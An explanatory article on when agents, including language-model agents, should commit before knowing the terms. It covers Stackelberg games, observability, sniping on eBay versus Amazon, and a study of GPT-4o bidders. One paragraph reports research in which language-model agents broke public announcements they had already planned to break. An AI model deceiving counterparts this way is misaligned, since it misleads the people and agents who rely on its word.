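# How AI agents should commit when their payoff depends on others' later choices

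## What it means to commit before the terms are known

A person who bets on a horse at a racetrack often does not know what the bet will pay. In a parimutuel betting pool, the operator collects all the stakes, deducts a share and divides the rest among the winning bets. The odds become final only when betting closes. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 dollars, 100 of them on one horse, and the operator keeps 20 percent. If betting stopped there and the horse won, each dollar on it would pay 8 dollars. A bettor who staked 10 of those 100 dollars and thinks the horse has a one in five chance of winning expects 1.60 dollars back for each dollar staked. A minute before the close, someone else puts another 100 dollars on the same horse. The payout falls to 4.40 dollars and the expected return to 88 cents, but the first bettor cannot withdraw the stake.

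Here, committing means making a move that one cannot withdraw, or can withdraw only at a loss. The terms are the price, odds, wait or share that a participant ends up with. A bettor whose odds depend on later bets commits before knowing the terms. Buyers in auctions, people who join queues and parties to a negotiation are often in the same position, as are the programs that act for them, including language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose their moves.

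A bookmaker who offers fixed odds removes the uncertainty about the payout by agreeing it when the customer places the bet. A conditional commitment removes part of the uncertainty, because it takes effect only if the terms stay within a stated limit. For example, a bettor could order a 10-dollar bet on the horse on the condition that it pays at least 5 dollars for each dollar bet, the payout at which a one-in-five chance breaks even.

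Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this field, a best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for an agent, given what the others do. At 8 dollars, backing the horse was a best response to the other bets, but those bets were not yet final, and after the late money arrived, staying out would have been better. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

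Waiting looks like the obvious cure, and sometimes it is. But an early move can also change what the others do next.

### How moving first can pay

The standard illustration has two players, a leader and a follower, and two moves, S and C. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) takes the payoffs below from an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

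| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The table can describe a market with two firms, in which the leader plays S by flooding the market and the follower plays S by cutting back in response.

If both choose at the same moment, the leader plays C, because C gives it a higher payoff than S whatever the follower does (6 rather than 5, or 4 rather than 3). The follower can work this out and plays C too. Both get 4, and this is the only equilibrium. Suppose instead that the leader moves first, and that the follower sees the move and knows it can't be changed. If the leader plays S, the follower's best reply gives the follower 2 rather than 1 and gives the leader 5. If the leader plays C, the follower replies with C and the leader gets 4. So the leader plays S. Its value of commitment, the gain over simultaneous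 play, is 1, and the follower's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

The leader gains here by giving up an option. Once the follower has settled on S, the leader would prefer to switch to C, for a payoff of 6. That extra unit is a late-move advantage, which is the gain from moving when others can no longer respond, or after seeing what they did. A follower who suspects that the leader can still switch will not cut back at all, leaving the leader with 4. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats bargaining as a contest between adversaries who watch and interpret each other's behaviour. He later set out two conditions for a useful commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) describes them as being irreversible and reaching the rival reliably.

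Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. In every such game, the leader works out the follower's best response to each move it could make, then picks the move that gives it the highest payoff after that response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that engineers solve the same nested problem when they train one system against another that adapts to it, or fine-tune language models from human feedback. It identifies frozen weights and a reward model that nobody can alter as the machine-learning counterparts of a credible commitment, which is a promise that the follower believes.

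An announcement alone does not commit an agent. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed three frontier language models in six repeated games. In every round, each agent privately formed an intention, made a public announcement, then acted. Where deception was most common, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements were ones the agent had already planned to break. The same model kept its word perfectly in some games and almost never in others. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty and bind nobody. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A language-model agent that says it will play S therefore gives its rivals no commitment to respond to unless the rules, a deposit or some other penalty deter it from abandoning S.

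### When the follower may misread the move

Even a slight failure of Schelling's second condition can eliminate the first-mover advantage. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves but let the follower see the leader's choice with a little noise, and found that the advantage disappeared.

If the signal is right 99 times in 100, the game in the table above has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, those in which nobody randomises: both play C. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S, because the follower would then treat any C signal as an error and cut back regardless. The leader could therefore play C and collect 6, and so would not play S. When both play C, the follower expects C and dismisses any S signal as an error, so a leader who switched to S would get 3 instead of 4.

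van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on that restriction. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller give its formulas for a game of the same shape, and they fit this table as well. Write ε for the chance that the signal is wrong. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always answers an S signal with S, and answers a C signal with S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

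With 1 percent noise, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time, and the follower still cuts back after a C signal about 49 percent of the time. A C signal is equally likely to come from a real C or a misread S. Cutting back would gain the follower 1 if the leader played S and lose it 1 if the leader played C, so the follower is indifferent and willing to randomise. It responds with C just often enough that the leader gains nothing by playing C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost all of the original 5.

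Turocy computed every equilibrium of the noisy game and found three when the signal is 99 percent accurate: one where both players choose C, a mixed one where the leader rarely plays S, and the mixed one just described. The last exists as long as the signal is at least 75 percent accurate, and at 75 percent the leader's expected payoff is still 4.5.

The dispute is therefore about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory selects the one near the leader's outcome. Huck and Müller tested it with students in Berlin, using 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level, over five rounds in which nobody met the same opponent twice. Numbered chips drawn from an urn by the participants determined whether the follower received a false signal. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth, when 18 of the followers also played S. With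 10 percent noise, fewer leaders played S at first, but the number rose from 7 to 14. Oddly, with a perfect signal, the number fell from 15 to 14 after an early rise; Huck and Müller suspect that the students were bored.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reviews the later work, whose findings are mixed. People tend to ignore small amounts of noise and respond to the signal as if it were true, which is why leading is an advantage in laboratory experiments. However, Oechssler and Schlag (2000) studied mathematical models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's game, and almost all of them ended with both sides playing C. Programs that learn by trial and error may resemble those models more than they resemble human subjects, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about such programs.

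Commitment can also lose its value when observing the leader is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) showed that if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to see it. Commitment regains its value if the theory allows for players' mistakes.

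Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer base their objection to this whole line of results on that point. They argue that the follower ignores the signal, or declines to buy it, only because equilibrium theory assumes the follower is already completely certain about the leader. Any real doubt about the leader's aims or competence makes the signal worth looking at, and the leader can then influence the follower. This seems right for most settings in which AI agents trade or bargain, since few of them know what program is on the other side.

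In one example, the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The leader earns 6 if both players move simultaneously and 7 if its commitment is fully visible. Commitment gains the leader nothing when p is 2/3 or less, and it earns the leader the full 7 when p is 3/4 or more. These thresholds are specific to the example's payoffs, but they show that a commitment can be worthless even when the follower is more likely than not to see it.

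### When the second mover does better

Moving first is not always better, even when the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. The outcome depends on the follower's reaction function, which gives its best response to each move the leader could make. Esther Gal-Or gave the general condition for two identical players in 1985, and *Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Duopoly* (Chuman, 2010) restates it. The first mover earns more if the follower's reaction function slopes down, meaning the follower backs off when the leader moves aggressively. The second mover earns more if the function slopes up, meaning the follower responds aggressively too.

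In a simple market, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one commits first, it makes 6 units and the other's best response is to make 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9.

In the other market, two shops with no costs set prices, and each sells 4 units plus its rival's price minus its own. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4 and again earn 16. If one shop commits first, it charges 6. Its rival then raises its price only to 5, so the rival sells 5 units and the leader sells 3. The leader earns 18, as in the first market, but the follower earns 25.

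The price leader still earns more than in simultaneous play, but the follower earns even more. When the follower sees the move clearly, a leader can always choose what it would have chosen in simultaneous play, so leading need not leave it worse off. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proved that, for a broad class of symmetric games, the follower earns either more than the leader, like the shop with 25, or less than in simultaneous play, like the firm with 9.

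This changes how the two sides behave when each can choose when to move. In the quantity market, a firm does better by moving early whatever its rival does. It earns 16 instead of 9 if the rival also moves early, and 18 instead of 16 if the rival waits. Both therefore move early and earn 16 each. In the price market, each shop wants the other to go first, but if both wait until the end, each earns 16, less than either would have earned by leading.

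### Reasons to wait and reasons to move early

The players so far had no private information. When an agent knows something the others do not, its move can reveal it. Information leakage is what others can infer about an agent's values or knowledge from its moves or messages. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, gave the leader in the quantity market private information about demand. A large output would suggest to the follower that demand is strong, so the leader produces less to try to signal that demand is weak. The follower infers the leader's information anyway. In a wide range of cases the follower ends up better off than the leader, although leading is normally an advantage in this kind of market.

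Rasmusen and Yoon (2010), in *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry*, worked out how accurate information must be before the advantage switches between moving first and moving second. Two firms each choose one of two markets to enter, without knowing which is larger. One firm has a private tip that is right with probability p. The other knows how reliable the tip is but not what it is. Either firm may enter at once or wait a period, and a firm that waits can see which market the other entered, but not what it earned there.

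Suppose that two firms are choosing between a big market and a small one, and only one firm has a tip about which is which. A firm alone in the big market earns 10, a firm alone in the small one earns 2, and two firms in the same market earn half those amounts each. By Rasmusen and Yoon's formula, the rival will copy an informed firm that goes first if p, the probability that the tip is right, is above 0.75. With a tip that is right 60 percent of the time, the rival chooses the other market. The informed firm expects 6.8 if it goes first and 6 if it goes second, so it should lead. With a tip that is right 90 percent of the time, the rival copies it, so going first brings only 4.6, while waiting brings 6.9. The better tip makes going first worth less, and Rasmusen and Yoon show that a firm may even prefer a poorer tip, to avoid attracting imitators.

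The two firms in the example also have different reasons to wait. The uninformed firm waits to learn from its rival's choice, and gains only if it sees that choice. The informed firm expects the same 6.9 whether it follows its rival or moves at the same time, so it learns nothing of value by waiting. It gains only by concealing its own choice so that nobody can copy it. When both motives are present, each side waits for the other to move. *Endogenous Timing of Actions under Conflict* (Yoon, 2007) describes the result as a war of attrition, and in such cases a penalty for delay can help because it gets somebody to move.

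Concealment also matters in negotiation, where a party often hides its reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make the deal. An early offer can narrow the other side's guesses about that price.

An agent may also wait so that others have no time to reply. This can work even if the agent has no secret to keep and learns nothing by waiting, but it requires a hard close, a fixed end time after which the operator accepts no moves. Online auction bidders rely on a hard close when they snipe, which means bidding in the last moments. A soft close extends the auction whenever a late bid arrives, so others can reply.

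An agent may instead move early to deter others, as the leader does by playing S and the quantity leader by producing 6 units. It may move early to secure a place when the order of arrival decides the terms, as in a queue. Or it may do so to avoid being shut out if the deadline passes, capacity runs out or a rival takes the only market worth having. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models firms entering a market that face this risk of being shut out but also want to learn from others' experience. In the model, there is a first-mover advantage early on and a second-mover advantage later.

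These motives differ in how much the agent must reveal. Deterrence works only if the rival sees the move and believes it. An agent that wants a place in the queue, or wants to get in before a deadline, only needs the operator to record its move. It can therefore use a commit–reveal procedure, in which participants submit sealed moves and open them only after all moves are in. This lets the agent commit early without giving rivals anything to copy, but a sealed move cannot deter them.

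## Online auctions with a fixed end: eBay and Amazon

A seller on eBay sets a minimum bid and a closing time, usually a week away. Buyers enter the most they would pay, and eBay's software then bids for them in small steps up to that maximum, a system called proxy bidding. The buyer with the highest maximum wins and pays the second-highest maximum plus one small increment, though never more than their own maximum. While the auction runs, everyone can see the current price but not the leader's maximum.

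Suppose one collector enters a maximum bid of 100 dollars for a coin, another enters 60, and the bid increment is 1 dollar. The first collector leads at a price of 61 dollars. If a third collector then enters 80, the price rises to 81, but the first collector still leads.

A maximum bid of this kind is a conditional commitment. Buyers cannot lower it later, but they owe nothing if the price goes past it. Waiting seems pointless, since buyers never pay more than their own limit. In 1999 eBay's help pages advised buyers to enter their absolute maximum early and let the software bid for them.

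The economist William Vickrey supplied the theory behind this advice in 1961. He analysed auctions in which each buyer submits one sealed bid and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is then a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever your rivals bid. This is because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do, which is the highest rival bid. If the coin is worth 100 to you, bidding 90 never lowers the price you pay, and it loses you the coin if the highest rival bid is 95. If you bid 110, the only extra auctions you win are ones where you pay more than 100.

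Many eBay buyers ignored the advice. In November 2000, eSnipe, a service that automatically bids in the last seconds of eBay auctions, came up for sale on eBay. *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) reproduces the bid history. The auction ran for ten days, and the first bid came on the tenth. The price was $25,300 a minute before the end and closed at $35,877.77.

### Why one early bid is not always best

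Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, proved that Vickrey's result does not hold on eBay, where buyers can watch the price and respond. In their model, a bid placed before the last moment always arrives, and rivals have time to answer it. Nobody can answer a bid placed at the last moment, but it arrives only with probability p, because connections can be slow or fail. Software does not remove this risk. In September 2000, 4.5 percent of bids placed through the bidding service eSnipe failed to get through, according to Roth and Ockenfels's *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*.

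In the proof, one buyer faces two different opponents. Suppose the buyer values a coin at 100, the minimum bid is 10, the increment is 1 and p is 0.9.

One opponent bids 10 at the start and does nothing while in the lead, but bids 150 as soon as anyone outbids them. An early bid of 100 would lose to this opponent, so the buyer's best reply is to wait until the last moment to bid 100. That bid has a 90% chance of arriving in time and winning the coin for 11, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.9 × (100 − 11), or 80.1.

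The other opponent never bids. An early bid of 100 then wins the coin for 10, a certain gain of 90. Waiting until the last moment would reduce the expected gain to 81, because the bid might get lost.

Ockenfels and Roth conclude that no strategy is a best response to both opponents, so the buyer has no dominant strategy. Their argument has a small gap, because a buyer who waits if an opening bid appears and bids early if none does would do as well as possible against either opponent. This can be fixed by having the passive opponent also open with 10 and then never bid again, so that the buyer can tell the two apart only by outbidding them. Bidding early then earns the buyer 89 against the passive opponent, compared with 80.1 for waiting, but earns nothing against the one who retaliates.

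Many real buyers behave like the opponent who jumps to 150, though on a smaller scale. Incremental bidders start low and raise their maximum each time someone outbids them, until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. Some may be confusing eBay with an ordinary auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Suppose an incremental bidder values the coin at 110 and has opened with the minimum. A rival who values it at 100 will lose by bidding early but can win it for 11 by sniping.

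In one eBay auction from June 2001, the eventual winner took the lead at $20,100 about three hours before the close. With five minutes left, another buyer bid $25,095 and then raised the bid twice more, but never took the lead. Ockenfels and Roth estimate that the winner would probably have saved more than $2,000 by bidding after this rival, too late for the rival to respond.

### When both buyers wait

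Sniping can be profitable even if everyone understands the rules. Suppose the minimum bid is m, and two buyers each value the coin at H and know this about each other. If both bid H early, the price rises to H and the winner gains nothing.

Ockenfels and Roth found another equilibrium, in which each buyer waits until the last moment and then bids H. If either bids earlier, the other immediately bids H too, and the price rises to H. This threat is credible because both buyers bidding H early is also an equilibrium. With H = 100, m = 10 and p = 0.9, waiting leads to the following outcomes.

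| Bids that arrive | Chance | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 100 | 0 |
| Only one | 18% | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 1% | no sale | none |

Each buyer has a 9 percent chance, p(1 − p), of being the only one whose bid arrives, which gives an expected payoff of p(1 − p)(H − m) = 0.09 × 90 = 8.1, compared with 0 if they bid early.

The seller's expected revenue falls from 100 to 82.8. The two buyers gain 16.2 of the lost 17.2. The remaining 1 is lost to everyone because, with probability (1 − p)², or 1 percent, neither bid arrives and a coin that both buyers value at 100 stays unsold. Roth and Ockenfels describe the buyers' behavior as a kind of implicit collusion against the seller. The buyers need not communicate, and each profits from the chance that the other's bid gets lost.

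Buyers profit only from that chance. Each buyer's expected gain peaks at 22.5, when half of all late bids get lost. It would be about 3.9 at eSnipe's failure rate and zero if every late bid arrived.

The two buyers' values can differ, but not by too much. Suppose one buyer values the coin at 100 and the other at 80, and the increment is negligible. The stronger buyer expects 24.3 if both wait (0.09 × 90 plus 0.81 × 20) and 20 if both bid early, so waiting is still better. If the weaker buyer's value is only 50, the stronger buyer expects 48.6 from waiting and 50 from bidding early, so bidding early is better. With these numbers, the arrangement to wait holds as long as the weaker buyer values the coin at about 57 or more.

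### How an early bid can give away expert knowledge

So far the buyers have known what the item is worth to them. Ockenfels and Roth also consider a dealer and a collector bidding on an antique that may be a fake. Only the dealer can tell whether it is genuine. The collector would pay 100 for a genuine piece, and the dealer, who has to resell it, would pay 95. A fake is worth nothing to either, and the minimum bid is again 10.

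If the dealer bids early, the collector can infer from that single bid that the piece is genuine, because a dealer would not bid on a fake. The collector then bids 100 and wins. If the dealer waits until the last moment to bid 95 and the collector has stayed out, the dealer gets the piece for 10 nine times in ten, an expected gain of 76.5.

The collector could also bid without waiting for a signal. But the collector would then win every fake, losing m each time, and would get a genuine piece at the minimum price only when the dealer's late bid failed to arrive. Write pF for the probability that the piece is fake and pG for the probability that it is genuine. Ockenfels and Roth show that bidding blind loses money on average if

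pF/pG > (1 − p)(H − m)/m.

With the same numbers as before, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 90/10 = 0.9. The collector therefore stays out if more than about 47 percent of such pieces are fakes, which lets the dealer snipe the genuine ones.

A collector who entered the full 100 would beat the dealer's 95, pay 96 and gain 4. The formula leaves out these gains because it assumes the collector loses whenever the dealer's bid arrives. Including them raises the threshold from 0.9 to 1.26, so more than 56 percent of the pieces would have to be fakes, but the dealer's reason for waiting stays the same.

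The dealer would also have a reason to bid late even if better technology ensured that late bids always arrived. Two equal bidders would no longer profit from both waiting, but a dealer facing a collector who stays out would gain 85 from a reliable snipe, compared with 76.5 from an unreliable one.

### What a soft close changes

Amazon also ran auctions at that time, with proxy bidding much like eBay's. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time (a hard close), while Amazon's stayed open past their scheduled end until ten minutes had passed without a bid (a soft close). A last-moment bid could still fail to go through on Amazon, but if it went through, rivals had time to respond.

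Ockenfels and Roth show by working backwards that two buyers with the same value H would no longer wait to bid. Every new bid must raise the price by at least one increment, and no sensible buyer bids above H, so the auction can be extended only a limited number of times. If it reaches the last possible extension, the buyers bid the price up to H and gain nothing. In the extension before that, a late bid either arrives and triggers this unprofitable contest or gets lost and achieves nothing. An early bid is at least as good and has no risk of getting lost. The same reasoning applies to each earlier extension, back to the original closing time, so both buyers bid early.

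The dealer does even worse. The collector can infer from any bid that the piece is genuine, and then has ten minutes to outbid the dealer, so the dealer never wins in equilibrium. A soft close protects the seller and the less informed buyer, but the dealer earns nothing from recognising a genuine antique. Roth and Ockenfels suggest that buyers with this expertise will prefer auctions with a hard close, so a seller of antiques who chooses a soft close might drive away the buyers best able to spot a valuable piece.

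Ockenfels and Roth warn against reading these examples as a general law. The argument about equal buyers assumes that a buyer who can gain nothing would still rather win than lose. Other combinations of values could produce late bidding on Amazon too, and a single early bid isn't a dominant strategy there either. But a soft close removes the advantage of sniping against an incremental bidder, who can always reply.

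### When people bid on the two sites

Roth and Ockenfels compared 480 eBay and Amazon auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. The sample included 120 computer auctions and 120 antiques auctions from each site, with 2,279 bidders in total. For Amazon, they timed each bid against the deadline that would have applied if that bid and all later ones had not been made. Each late bid extended the auction, so no Amazon bid would have counted as late if measured against the actual close.

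| Time left at the auction's last bid | eBay auctions | Amazon auctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or less | 68% | 23% |
| 10 minutes or less | 55% | 11% |
| 5 minutes or less | 50% | 3% |
| 1 minute or less | 37% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds or less | 12% | 0% |

Late bidding on eBay also varied with the goods, as 59 percent of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40 percent of computer auctions. On Amazon the figure was about 3 percent for both. Most of the computers were new and had known retail prices, whereas valuing an antique often takes an expert. The difference on eBay fits the dealer example, in which experts snipe to conceal what they know.

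The evidence from comparing antiques with computers is weaker than the rest. When Ockenfels and Roth collected data on another 308 eBay auctions in October 2000, they found no statistically significant difference between the two categories. They suggest that a new section of eBay for dealers and leading auction houses may have drawn the experts away, but they did not test this.

Ockenfels and Roth measured a bidder's experience by the number of ratings the bidder had received from trading partners. More experienced bidders were more likely to bid in the last ten minutes on eBay and less likely to do so on Amazon, although the Amazon result was only weakly significant.

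Roth and Ockenfels also sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, and a fifth of them replied. Of those who replied, 91 percent said they had planned early on to bid late, and most said they wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About 10 percent, mostly experienced antiques buyers, said they bid late to avoid revealing what they knew. One wrote that when a known expert bids early, "you have authenticated the item for free." But 86 percent had at some point started to enter a bid and seen the auction close before it arrived, and about 90 percent had sometimes planned to bid late and then been unavailable when the auction ended.

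### The laboratory test

eBay and Amazon differed in more than their endings. eBay had many more items and bidders, and experts might have preferred it for other reasons. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed these differences by assigning people at random to auctions in a laboratory.

The experiment had 180 participants, in 30 groups of six. In each auction, two people from the same group competed for an artificial item. Each privately learned their own value for the item, a random amount between 6 and 10 dollars, and the winner received their value minus the price in cash. The minimum bid was 1 dollar and the increment 25 cents. Everyone played 20 auctions with changing opponents, but a matching error spoiled some of the last two, so the researchers reported only the first 18.

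Three versions of the auction began with an early stage, in which both bidders could bid in repeated rounds until a round passed without a bid. In the late stage, each could place one more bid. Two versions had a hard close, so the auction ended after the late stage. Late bids had an 80 percent chance of arriving in one of these versions and always arrived in the other. The third version had a soft close, in which late bids also had an 80 percent chance of arriving, but any that arrived restarted the early stage. Eight groups played each of these versions, and the remaining six groups played an auction with a single sealed bid.

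| Version | Bidders who bid late in the 18th auction | Early-stage price as a share of the final price, among experienced bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Soft close, 80% of late bids arrive | about 10% | over 90% |
| Hard close, 80% of late bids arrive | about 50% | about 70% |
| Hard close, all late bids arrive | about 80% | under 50% |

In each of the three versions, around 40 percent of people bid late in their first auction. As they gained experience, bidders facing a hard close bid late more often, while those facing a soft close almost stopped doing so. So the different endings were enough to produce the pattern on the two websites.

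The last column of the table shows how the delay affected price discovery, which is how well early prices predict the final one. With a hard close and reliable late bids, the price at the end of the early stage was less than half of what the winner paid, so anyone using it to judge their chances would have been badly misled.

The two hard-close versions also help to separate the reasons for sniping. Mutual waiting is profitable only if late bids sometimes get lost, so if it explained the sniping, people should have sniped more when 20 percent of late bids failed, but they sniped less. Ariely and colleagues infer that much of the sniping was a best response to incremental bidders, because a late bid against them is worth most when it is certain to arrive. They also found that people earned less the more early bids they placed under a hard close.

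In theory, both bidders in this experiment could still have chosen to wait until the end. Ariely and colleagues worked through the case least favourable to waiting, in which one bidder values the item at 10 dollars, the other values it at 6, and each late bid has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If both wait, the bidder with the higher value expects to gain 4 dollars, the same as from an early bidding war, and the other expects 80 cents instead of nothing. For every other pair of values, the bidder with the higher value expects at least as much from mutual waiting as from a bidding war. Participants nevertheless placed many early bids and raised them when outbid.

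Sellers did slightly better with a soft close, and the item went to the person who valued it most a little more often. The hard close did worse because some late bids were lost. In the last nine auctions, the person with the higher value won 98 percent of the time and the median price was $6.73 when late bids always arrived, compared with 88 percent and $6.62 when some were lost. Ariely and colleagues caution against applying these figures to internet auctions, which have more bidders and fewer lost bids.

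### Is late bidding a mistake?

Late bidding looked like an error under Vickrey's argument, and several observers at the time attributed it to inexperience or irrationality. People might put off bidding, or might not know that eBay would bid for them. They might become more attached to an item as the days pass, or find it only at the end because search pages put the auctions closing soonest at the top.

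Roth and Ockenfels point out that none of these habits should depend much on how an auction ends. If they were the main cause of late bidding, it would have been about as common on Amazon as on eBay. But 37 percent of eBay auctions had a bid in the final minute, compared with only one of the 240 Amazon auctions. If inexperience caused sniping, people would also stop as they learned, but on eBay the more experienced bidders sniped more. Different kinds of people may have chosen each site, but that can't explain the laboratory results, because participants there did not choose which rules they played under. They also had no searching to do and knew their values from the start.

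Inexperience accounts for some late bids. Less than 10 percent of survey respondents, mostly those with no ratings, seemed unaware of proxy bidding. Some people bid late on Amazon even though its rules gave them little reason to. These late bids became rarer with experience, as one would expect if they were mistakes.

Inexperience matters more among incremental bidders, because they are the ones snipers can exploit. In the October 2000 sample, 38 percent of bidders bid more than once, and they had fewer ratings on average than those who bid only once (61 against 92). Ockenfels and Roth also found that people bid more times when others in the same auction did so, which suggests that incremental bidders draw one another into bidding wars.

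Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, measured the gain from sniping by bidding in 566 eBay auctions of new film DVDs in 2004. They set a value for each film, about 14 dollars on average, and bid that amount once per auction. In 294 auctions they bid on the first day, and in 272 they sniped, using a service that bid in the last five seconds. After adjusting for differences between the auctions, they found that sniping raised their chance of winning by about 9 percentage points but their average gain by only about 18 cents, slightly more than 1 percent of the average value.

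The gain from sniping was small because early bids had two opposite effects. They provoked incremental bidders, whose final bids were about $1.60 higher than when Ely and Hossain sniped. But they also kept other buyers away. An average of 2.5 rivals took part when Ely and Hossain bid early, compared with 3.9 when they sniped. Many sellers were offering the same DVDs at the same time, so a buyer who saw competition in one auction could go to another. This deterrent effect of early commitment nearly cancelled out the advantage of surprise. Sniping might gain more when an item has no close substitutes, because rivals couldn't switch to a similar auction.

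The experiment also counts against mutual waiting as an explanation of what happens on eBay. In that equilibrium, buyers wait until the end unless someone bids early, which makes rivals bid early too. If eBay buyers behaved this way, they should have sniped more in the auctions where Ely and Hossain sniped, but there was no significant difference. In addition, all but two of the 272 snipes arrived, and at that rate mutual waiting in the coin example would be worth only about 66 cents to each buyer.

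Sniping can also discourage new buyers from returning. A new buyer who bids less than they would really pay may regret losing to a last-second bid they would have beaten. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* that this experience made new eBay buyers between 4 and 18 percent less likely to return. A platform therefore has its own reason to care about how its auctions end, even if each snipe costs the seller very little.

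### Other remedies: sealed snipes, random end times and activity rules

To make sniping safe for everyone, Ockenfels and Roth suggested that eBay could accept last-minute bids in advance, keep them secret and count them all together immediately after the close. No late bid would then get lost, so buyers would not profit from all waiting until the end. If every buyer used this option, the result would be Vickrey's sealed-bid auction. In a sealed-bid auction, however, people who bid too little find out only when it is over. In the laboratory, this version raised the least revenue and was the least likely to give the item to the person who valued it most.

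Another remedy is to make the end unpredictable. In a candle auction, the auctioneer lights a candle and accepts bids until it goes out. *Experimental Investigation of Parachain Auctions* (Gehrlein and Häfner, 2021) traces the earliest accounts to fourteenth-century France, and English traders were still selling furs this way in the eighteenth century. The blockchain network Polkadot adopted a modern version. It accepts bids during a fixed period, then randomly picks a moment within that period, and the highest bids at that moment win.

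A random end time makes late bids unlikely to count. If the auction is equally likely to end at any point in the last hour, a bid placed one minute before the hour is up has a 1 in 60 chance of being in time. A random end also weakens an arrangement in which everyone waits to bid. Under a hard close, the other buyers always have time to respond to an early bid, whereas an auction with a random end may close before they do. However, the item can then go to whoever is leading when the auction ends, even if another buyer was about to offer more.

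In *Sudden Termination Auctions*, Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2012) found, both in theory and in experiments, that candle auctions were much faster than hard-close auctions and just as efficient. According to Gehrlein and Häfner, participants in those experiments largely bid their true values in rounds that might turn out to be the last. In *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values*, Füllbrunn (2009) found that the seller did better with a candle auction than with a hard close when the item was worth the same to every buyer but nobody knew exactly how much.

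Governments that auction radio spectrum sell many licences over many rounds and want bidders to see how prices are developing. The US Federal Communications Commission feared that late bidding would interfere with this, so it adopted activity rules that prevented bidders from joining only near the end.

Activity rules vary with the type of auction. In a clock auction, the auctioneer raises prices each round and bidders state which licences they want at those prices. An activity rule may let them reduce their demand but not increase it, so a company that asks for two licences in the first round cannot ask for five in the tenth. In auctions where bidders name their own prices, the rule may set a minimum and maximum increase, and the auction ends when a round brings no new bids. Some activity rules also bar bidders from moving to a larger package of licences than they bid for earlier, so a company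 that hides its interest in the early rounds cannot act on it later.

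## Language models bidding in an eBay-style auction

People tend to bid late in an auction with a hard close, and mostly stop doing so under a soft close. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; latest version September 2026) tests whether a language model responds to the two rules in the same way. The researchers wanted to know whether simulated bidders can help someone choose between auction designs meant for people. Their experiments with their main model covered more than 1,000 auctions and cost less than 400 dollars, while a comparable study with people costs about 15,000. The result also matters if language-model agents do the bidding.

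All the bidders in this test were copies of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in August 2024. That model is much less capable than those of late 2026.

### The simulated marketplace

Three copies of GPT-4o competed in each auction, which lasted ten periods, described to them as days. Each copy had its own value for the item, a random amount between 0 and 99 dollars. On each of the first nine days, the copies moved one after another in a random order disclosed to all of them. Each copy received the current and earlier prices, then either raised its maximum bid or held. As on eBay, the software bid for each copy up to its maximum. On the last day, all three copies moved at once, so none could respond to a last-day bid.

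Shah and colleagues gave each copy short instructions with no advice on when to bid. They told it that it was in an eBay auction, explained proxy bidding, said that it could bid at any time, "even on the final day", and told it to keep its value private. Before every move, the copy wrote a plan of up to 50 words.

In the hard-close version, the auction ended after day 10. In the soft-close version, it continued for another day whenever a last-day bid put a new bidder in the lead, and ended only when a final day passed without further bids. The copies' instructions gave a slightly broader rule, that any new maximum bid on the last day would extend the auction, so a copy that was already leading might have thought that raising its own maximum would extend it.

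Shah and colleagues recorded the last day on which the eventual winner raised its maximum. With a hard close, this was day 10 in 19 of 30 auctions, so the median was day 10. With a soft close, it was day 10 in only 2 of 30 auctions and an extra day in one other, and the median fell to 5.5. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance.

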